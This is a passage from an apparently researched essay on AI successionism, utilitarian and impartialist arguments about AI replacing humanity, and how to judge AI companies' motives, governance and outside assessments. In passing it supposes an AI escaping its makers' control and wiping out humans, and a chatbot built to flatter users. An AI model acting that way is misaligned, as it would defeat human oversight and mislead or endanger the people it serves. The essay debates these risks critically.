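Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term exempts too many people from criticism. Many technologists reject the idea that AI should replace us, but hope to merge with machines or upload their minds so that transformed versions of themselves inherit the future. That would still end humanity as a biological species. Merging may also differ less from replacement than they hope. Scott Alexander points out in *Should The Future Be Human?* that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. A person who merged with an AI might similarly stop contributing anything.

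### From a theory to a plan

Some effective altruists replied to Hendrycks on their forum, in a discussion titled *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that the movement is "very concerned about human extinction", almost obsessively. That is hard to deny, since its largest funder spends more on preventing catastrophes than on anything else.

But it matters what they count as extinction. According to Hendrycks, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished threats to "earth-originating intelligent life" from threats to humans. If humanity died out and happy AIs survived, only the second kind of disaster would have happened. Ordinary members have used similar language. A note in the forum's *Discussion Thread* for a debate about protecting "our" future explained that "our" included digital minds, because most of the value in the future probably depends on their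 flourishing. A person can accept that and still think the death of every human would be a dreadful tragedy, though not the worst thing that could happen.

Another commenter argued that even a successionist should want AI safety work to succeed. An AI that escaped its makers' control would pursue whatever goals it had, and there is no reason to expect those goals to include anybody's wellbeing. A third was less sure, because an AI could look after its own wellbeing extremely well and still wipe us out. Successionists and people who want humanity to survive may therefore work on the same problems for years before they discover that their goals differ.

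A utilitarian also has reasons to favour human control that don't depend on loving humanity. She may doubt that AIs can feel anything, or suspect that they would suffer. If she hands over the world and turns out to be wrong about either question, nobody will be able to take it back.

Moral uncertainty gives her another reason for caution, though not a completely reliable one. Shulman and Bostrom think the more plausible response is to set aside some resources for existing people, even if one thinks it would probably be better to give everything to super-beneficiaries. But they note that some methods of handling moral uncertainty do the opposite. If a person multiplies a small chance that total utilitarianism is true by the astronomical wellbeing at stake, she may give everything to the AIs even though she thinks the theory is probably false.

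She could also deny that we have any reason to create such minds. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought morality was about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, a happy AI that never exists has lost nothing, so we have no duty to build it, and we have a duty not to if it would harm people already alive. But, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a strict version of this view would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

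Most effective altruists would probably appeal to constraints instead, since releasing an AI in defiance of a public vote looks wrong even if it would do more good. A surgeon can believe that medicine should save as many lives as possible and still be horrified at the thought of killing a healthy visitor to get organs for five patients. When a theory requires a horrifying act, people usually conclude that something is wrong with the theory.

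Hendrycks admits that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. But his example isn't much like the surgeon's, because the surgeon would have to pick up a knife, whereas someone at an AI company might only have to approve a release a little too early, or leave an AI with slightly more control than the public would like. The horror that keeps people from murder is much less likely to keep them from accepting a small increase in risk, which people in the industry do every working day. So people don't always act on the theories they hold, but they are most likely to do so in the kind of case that worries Hendrycks.

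Hendrycks wants the US government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once AI can do most of the research itself. Officials would have to judge employees by their moral philosophy, and many employees could keep quiet about it. The policy would also miss Musk, the accelerationists and the resigned man Teslo met, while a law against handing control to AI would apply to them all.

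### Is impartial concern cold?

Hendrycks thinks many people dislike utilitarianism because it seems inhuman, and he illustrates this with two people whom Peter Singer admires. Paul Farmer, a doctor who treated the poor, called it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children. Zell Kravinsky, a philanthropist, said he would not let many children die so that his own could live. Utilitarians can defend parents who favour their own children because children do better when somebody loves them in particular, but a daughter might be unhappy to learn that her father preferred her for that reason.

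That is close to Bernard Williams's complaint about the husband who has "one thought too many" before he rescues his wife. His later essay *The Human Prejudice* applies the same idea to our species. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study humanity and conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He thought a person who sided with the aliens because their argument was impartial would have misunderstood her own position, and that the right question to ask her was which side she was on.

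Shulman and Bostrom cite that essay and accept that a community may have some right to favour its own members. They also warn that people have used such arguments to justify racial oppression and cruelty to animals. One forum commenter wrote more bluntly that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because it leads to a conclusion most of us dislike, but that slave owners wouldn't have liked its conclusions either.

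Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, objects to how impartial people see the world more than to what they conclude. She thinks effective altruists try to view it from no particular standpoint, treating feeling and experience only as obstacles. In her view, people need a trained sensitivity to notice what matters in a situation, so someone who sets feeling aside will miss things without knowing it. For instance, a researcher comparing care homes could count falls and infections accurately without noticing that the staff speak to residents as if they were objects.

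Richard Chappell replies that abstract benevolence, or concern for people we know only as a number, is a virtue. The case for it is that our feelings respond to whoever is in view. A photograph of one sick child can raise more money than a report on ten thousand, although each of the ten thousand is just as real. A person who helps them anyway, because she knows they exist, isn't colder than somebody moved only by the photograph. She gives strangers some of the concern that most people keep for those they can see.

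Chappell and Crary could both be right about the care homes, since the researcher needs to count the falls and also notice how the staff talk. Chappell's defence works less well for super-beneficiaries. The ten thousand children exist and could each lose their life. The happy AIs in Hendrycks's example don't exist yet, and if nobody builds them, no one will have gone without. Someone who would risk eight billion actual people for the sake of these AIs is thinking about a total rather than individuals, so the charge of coldness fits them much better than it fits a donor who buys bednets for strangers.

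Hendrycks would replace impartiality with "Eigenism", the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. It allows parents to put their children first and would let humanity give AIs some consideration without yielding to them. The forum commenters were unimpressed. One asked whether it would be right to favour one's own sex, since people often have closer ties to it. The same commenter said that a table in the paper on Eigenism gives the family dog about 75 per cent as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

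The theory might not even protect humanity from AI. Six years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom had considered a similar principle, that we may give more weight to those who share our communities and social lives. They noticed that this would soon include our AI advisers and personal assistants, and that we might have closer ties to them than to people on the other side of the world. A man who talks to his AI assistant all day and has never met anyone from Malawi could then have more reason to protect the assistant than a Malawian child with malaria.

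## How should motives count when we judge AI companies and their technology?

If a sincere wish to do good can lead to disaster, proving that an AI company is sincere isn't enough to clear it. People usually argue about these companies' motives because they want to know whether the technology is good, what the company will do next, or whether they can take its word. Motives have almost no bearing on whether the technology is good. They are evidence of what a company will do, though often weaker than people assume, and a poor reason to take its word on anything that somebody could check.

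### Good intentions and bad tools

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argued in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019) that good intentions don't make a technology good. He complained that computer scientists who work on projects for "social good" seldom say what "good" means or ask what kind of social change their software will bring about. He compared their approach to a "greedy algorithm", which always takes whichever step looks best at the moment. A series of such steps can end far short of the best possible result, even if each one is an improvement.

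Suppose a team that hates to see people jailed needlessly builds a program to help judges decide whom to release before trial, by predicting who will be arrested again. If the police mostly patrol poor districts, people there will have more arrests for the same conduct, and the program will rate them as more dangerous. It might still do better than a harsh judge, or it might make an unfair system look scientific and so harder to reform. To find out, we would have to study the program and the courts that use it, rather than the team's motives.

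A motive can still suggest where to look for faults. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has a reason to make the chatbot flattering, so testers should check for flattery, though they may not find any.

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical principles, committees or research that make a company look responsible and help it avoid binding rules. In 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge against a European Commission expert group he belonged to. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group's final guidelines called them "critical concerns".

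In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P makes a similar charge against the idea of safety itself. Suppose an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with her race, and gives no explanation. The system hasn't crashed and nobody has hacked it, so its owner can call it safe, and the applicant can't prove that it harmed her. Deepak P thinks the word "safety" can therefore give harmful AI a "veneer of safety". This is a fair criticism of the 2023 government initiatives the article discusses, but it is less fair to safety researchers. Deepak P calls the applicant's case one of misalignment, which many of these researchers regard as their central problem.

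A company can engage in ethics washing even when its ethics team is sincere, if the sales department quotes the team's reports while product managers ignore them. Asking whether the team has ever stopped or changed a product that would have made money is more useful than asking whether it is sincere. Critics need a test like this too, because if they treat every safety measure as ethics washing, nothing the company does could count in its favour.

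### Why people dislike mixed motives

Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years by running events for causes such as AIDS and breast cancer research. The company collapsed after a public outcry over his pay of nearly $400,000 a year. By his account, donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, describe this case and report four experiments on the attitude behind it. In one, people read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace only because he wants to date her. Those who read that she worked at a homeless shelter thought him less moral than those who read that she worked at a coffee shop. In another, a shop owner who wants good publicity either gives millions to charity or spends the same amount on advertising, and readers thought less of him when he gave. Two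 later teams repeated these experiments with larger samples and found the same thing. The table gives average ratings out of 9, and each sample includes some people who read other versions of the story:

| Experiment | People in the study | He gains and a charity benefits | He gains and no charity benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, Newman and Cain | 162 | 4.75 | 5.62 |
| Volunteer, Hafenbrädl | 798 | 4.63 | 5.33 |
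| Shop owner, Newman and Cain | 145 | 5.70 | 6.34 |
| Shop owner, Alcala and colleagues | 501 | 5.28 | 6.76 |

This dislike can cost charities money. Newman and Cain asked people to imagine running a charity and choosing between two fundraisers. Daniel kept a fee equal to 5 per cent of what he raised for the charity, while his rival raised less but charged only $10,000. On average, people were willing to forgo $173,470 for their charity rather than hire Daniel. Those who imagined running a corporation would forgo only $59,090. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment too, in *The tainted altruism effect*, and found a similar result.

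Newman and Cain think that when a donor gains from giving, people imagine someone giving for unselfish reasons, but when an advertiser is purely selfish, they don't wonder whether he could have been more generous. When they reminded readers that the shop owner could have spent the money on advertising instead, his rating for giving rose to 6.53. When they reminded other readers that the advertiser could have given the money away, the advertiser's rating fell to 5.49. A brief reminder therefore reversed the result, and Alcala's team found the same reversal.

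Hafenbrädl (2026) offers a deeper explanation in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, arguing that people reserve praise and trust for those who make a sacrifice to help, so someone who seems to want the praise without the sacrifice looks like a cheat. In his version of the volunteering story, the man sometimes admits to the woman at the start that he is only there because he wants to date her. When he did, participants rated him almost the same at the shelter (5.07) as at the coffee shop (5.09).

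When an AI company sells chatbots and says it works for humanity, people may compare it with an imaginary laboratory that has no self-interest, but never ask whether a rival that makes no such claim could do more good. They could then prefer the rival even if it does less to prevent harm. But if the company's reputation for altruism brings it better recruits or gentler regulation, the public can reasonably ask whether it has earned those benefits.

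### How much is a warning worth?

Motives matter more when we try to predict what a company will do. Suppose an outsider thinks it is equally likely that a company is sincere about safety or that it isn't. The company then warns the public that AI could be disastrous. Let's say that 90 per cent of sincere companies would give this warning, and so would 80 per cent of insincere ones, because it makes them look responsible. The chance that the company is sincere is now

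(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

So the outsider has learned very little. Now suppose that instead of giving a warning, the company cancels a profitable launch because of a fault that customers would never have noticed. If 40 per cent of sincere companies would do this but only 5 per cent of insincere ones, the chance that it is sincere rises to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 89%.

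Most sincere companies wouldn't have cancelled the launch either. But the cancellation is still strong evidence of sincerity, because a sincere company is eight times as likely as an insincere one to cancel, and only slightly more likely to give a warning.

But the public needs to know how the company will behave, and sincere companies don't always behave well. Suppose a sincere company would delay a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time and an insincere one 20 per cent of the time:

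| What the outsider has seen | Chance the company is sincere | Chance it would delay a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| A warning | 53% | 46% |
| A cancelled launch | 89% | 64% |
| A launch it could have cancelled but didn't | 39% | 39% |

With these invented percentages, even very good evidence of sincerity leaves a 36 per cent chance that the company would release the dangerous model.

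Repeated warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. Ten independent warnings would raise the chance that a company is sincere from 50 to about 76 per cent, but one company's warnings are not independent, because a company that has decided to sound worried will give all ten. An act can also look more costly than it is. If the cancelled launch would probably have led to an expensive lawsuit, perhaps 30 per cent of insincere companies would have cancelled it too, and the chance that the company is sincere would be only 57 per cent.

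The Anthropic founders' promise to give away most of their shares is weaker evidence of sincerity than keeping it would be, because they can still change their minds. When Jacob Coxon resigned before his shares vested, he gave good evidence of his own sincerity, but not of Anthropic's. If the most worried employees are the ones who leave, the company may become less cautious with each resignation.

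People can see the same evidence and still disagree. Someone who first gave the company a 10 per cent chance of being sincere should raise that to 47 per cent after the cancelled launch, and could still reasonably think it more likely to be insincere.

### Do we trust people who calculate?

Many people distrust anyone who would break a moral rule to get better results, which is a problem for effective altruists even when their motives are good. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested this in five studies. Participants learned how somebody had answered a dilemma, such as whether to push one man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. They thought people who refused to sacrifice the one were more moral and trustworthy than people who would, and trusted them with more money in economic games.

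In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained why people distrust someone who judges by consequences. Speaking from that person's point of view, he said, "I might decide to break the rule in my interaction with you." It is risky to rely on a friend who keeps promises only when doing so does the most good.

The finding has held up fairly well. FORRT's replication database has an entry, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, that lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. But *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) found that the result depends a lot on who is judging. People trusted others who agreed with them about whether to accept the sacrifice.

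The distrust may also be misplaced. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports a trust game with real money. One player could send money to another, who received a multiple of it and chose how much to return. Players sent an average of 69.2 per cent of the money available to people who had refused, in the dilemma, to sacrifice one person for five, and 57.7 per cent to people who had chosen the sacrifice, according to Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2019), in *Correction*. Yet those who had refused were no more trustworthy in returning the money. Bostyn and Roets found the same in their trust game, though people who had refused the sacrifice cooperated more in a game where a whole group shared the proceeds.

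Two consequentialist ideas could cause the distrust: that it's sometimes right to harm one person to help others, and that strangers matter as much as friends. *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018) tested them separately, partly with a trust game in which participants could send up to 30 cents. Willingness to do harm reduced trust much more consistently than treating strangers and friends equally did. Participants preferred a friend or spouse who put loved ones first, but had no such preference when choosing a political leader.

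These results give us little reason to distrust a chief executive for caring about strangers, because a chief executive is more like a political leader than a spouse. A willingness to break rules for the greater good is more worrying, as the harm to Bankman-Fried's customers shows. But how someone answers a trolley problem, or behaves when only 30 cents is at stake, is poor evidence of what they will do with a dangerous model and a trillion-dollar company.

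### Motives in court

A jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit over the founding ideals of OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015. OpenAI began as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and Musk gave it $38 million. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019, after he had left the board. He sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two other co-founders, had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts and enriched themselves.

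Much of the three-week trial was about the founders' motives. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about an old journal entry in which Brockman had called it "morally bankrupt" to exclude Musk and set up a profit-making company. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI's side answered that Musk had demanded control, left when the others refused, and sued only once he had a competing company.

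On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim, and argued that they should run from 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

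OpenAI won, but the court never decided whether the company had betrayed its purpose. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Two of his companies are also suing OpenAI over competition in the chatbot market, and a Texas jury will hear that case in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

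If the jurors had reached the main claim, they would have had to decide whether Musk's money came with a binding purpose, which OpenAI's lawyers denied, and whether the defendants violated that purpose. They wouldn't have had to decide whether Altman cared about humanity, because someone can breach a charitable trust with good motives or comply with one out of fear of being sued.

Musk's motives wouldn't have settled the case either. He may well have wanted to hurt a competitor, but his claim could still have been valid. OpenAI raised an "unclean hands" defence, which can defeat a claim because of the claimant's own misconduct. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the defence rested on Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business. It concerned his conduct, not his motives, and the jury didn't decide it.

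In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a non-profit to its purpose. Musk, one of the richest people in the world and a co-founder of OpenAI, couldn't get a ruling on its purpose, so an ordinary donor has little hope of getting one.

### Charters and trustees

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated purpose. This protects directors who turn down a profitable but dangerous project, but does much less to make them turn it down, because the law doesn't fix how much weight the purpose must have and only shareholders with a large enough stake can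 sue over the balance. Members of the public can't enforce the charter, even if they think the company is endangering everyone.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiating for almost a year with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to Murray and Andhov, the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and keeps some special governance rights. Microsoft owns 27 per cent, and employees and other investors own the rest. Murray and Andhov describe the result as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

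OpenAI's non-profit had stronger formal powers in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him to be candid. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees objected, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they couldn't make the staff stay, and without researchers the laboratory would have been of little use to anyone.

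Anthropic's answer to this problem is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic hold a special class of shares that would eventually let them elect a majority of the board. This should help when a decision that is good for the share price is bad for everyone else. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the trustees could face a revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced.

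Financially independent trustees may still share the founders' assumptions. In spring 2025 the trust had three members, all with links to effective altruism. Zachary Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran a charity that GiveWell had long funded. They had no shares to protect, and they probably understood the company's mission better than most directors would. But if it is a mistake to believe that careful people should build dangerous AI first, trustees from the founders' own circle may be slow to notice it.

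### Disclosure and outside assessment

How well outsiders can judge a company for themselves depends on what it discloses. Deepak P distinguishes between publishing a system's code and training data, stating the goals it serves, and explaining each of its decisions. If an insurer truthfully says that its system aims to reduce fraud, a customer whose claim the system rejected still won't know why. Deepak P also criticises a 2023 US order for making developers share safety results with the government but not the public.

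Admitting to a conflict of interest is also useful, but it can make advice more biased. Hafenbrädl's volunteer avoided the usual penalty by confessing, but he wasn't giving anyone advice. In an experiment Cain published with George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An Anthropic researcher who mentions her shares before assessing a model has been honest, but her listeners still need someone without shares to check the assessment.

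METR, which takes no money from AI companies, did this kind of checking in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This matters for safety because a company whose AI speeds up its research may have less time to find faults in each model. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

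The correction is equally useful whether Anthropic's understatement came from optimism, self-interest or an honest mistake. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share-listing document that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Outsiders could now compare the company's account with somebody else's, though the timing doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the statement.

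Letting METR in also counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, since a company with something to hide would be less likely to admit an assessor who might contradict it in public. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and would give a sincere company good reason to redact the evidence, but an insincere company could say the same, so the redactions are hardly evidence of motive either way. Because of them, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's on the most important points.

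That is still an improvement, because METR doesn't profit when the models sell. But its staff have ties to the company. Joe Benton, for example, went there from Anthropic's safety team. The larger weakness is that the company decided how much the public could see. If a regulator could require access and had its own experts to review the redactions, outsiders would learn just as much from a company that didn't want to be inspected.
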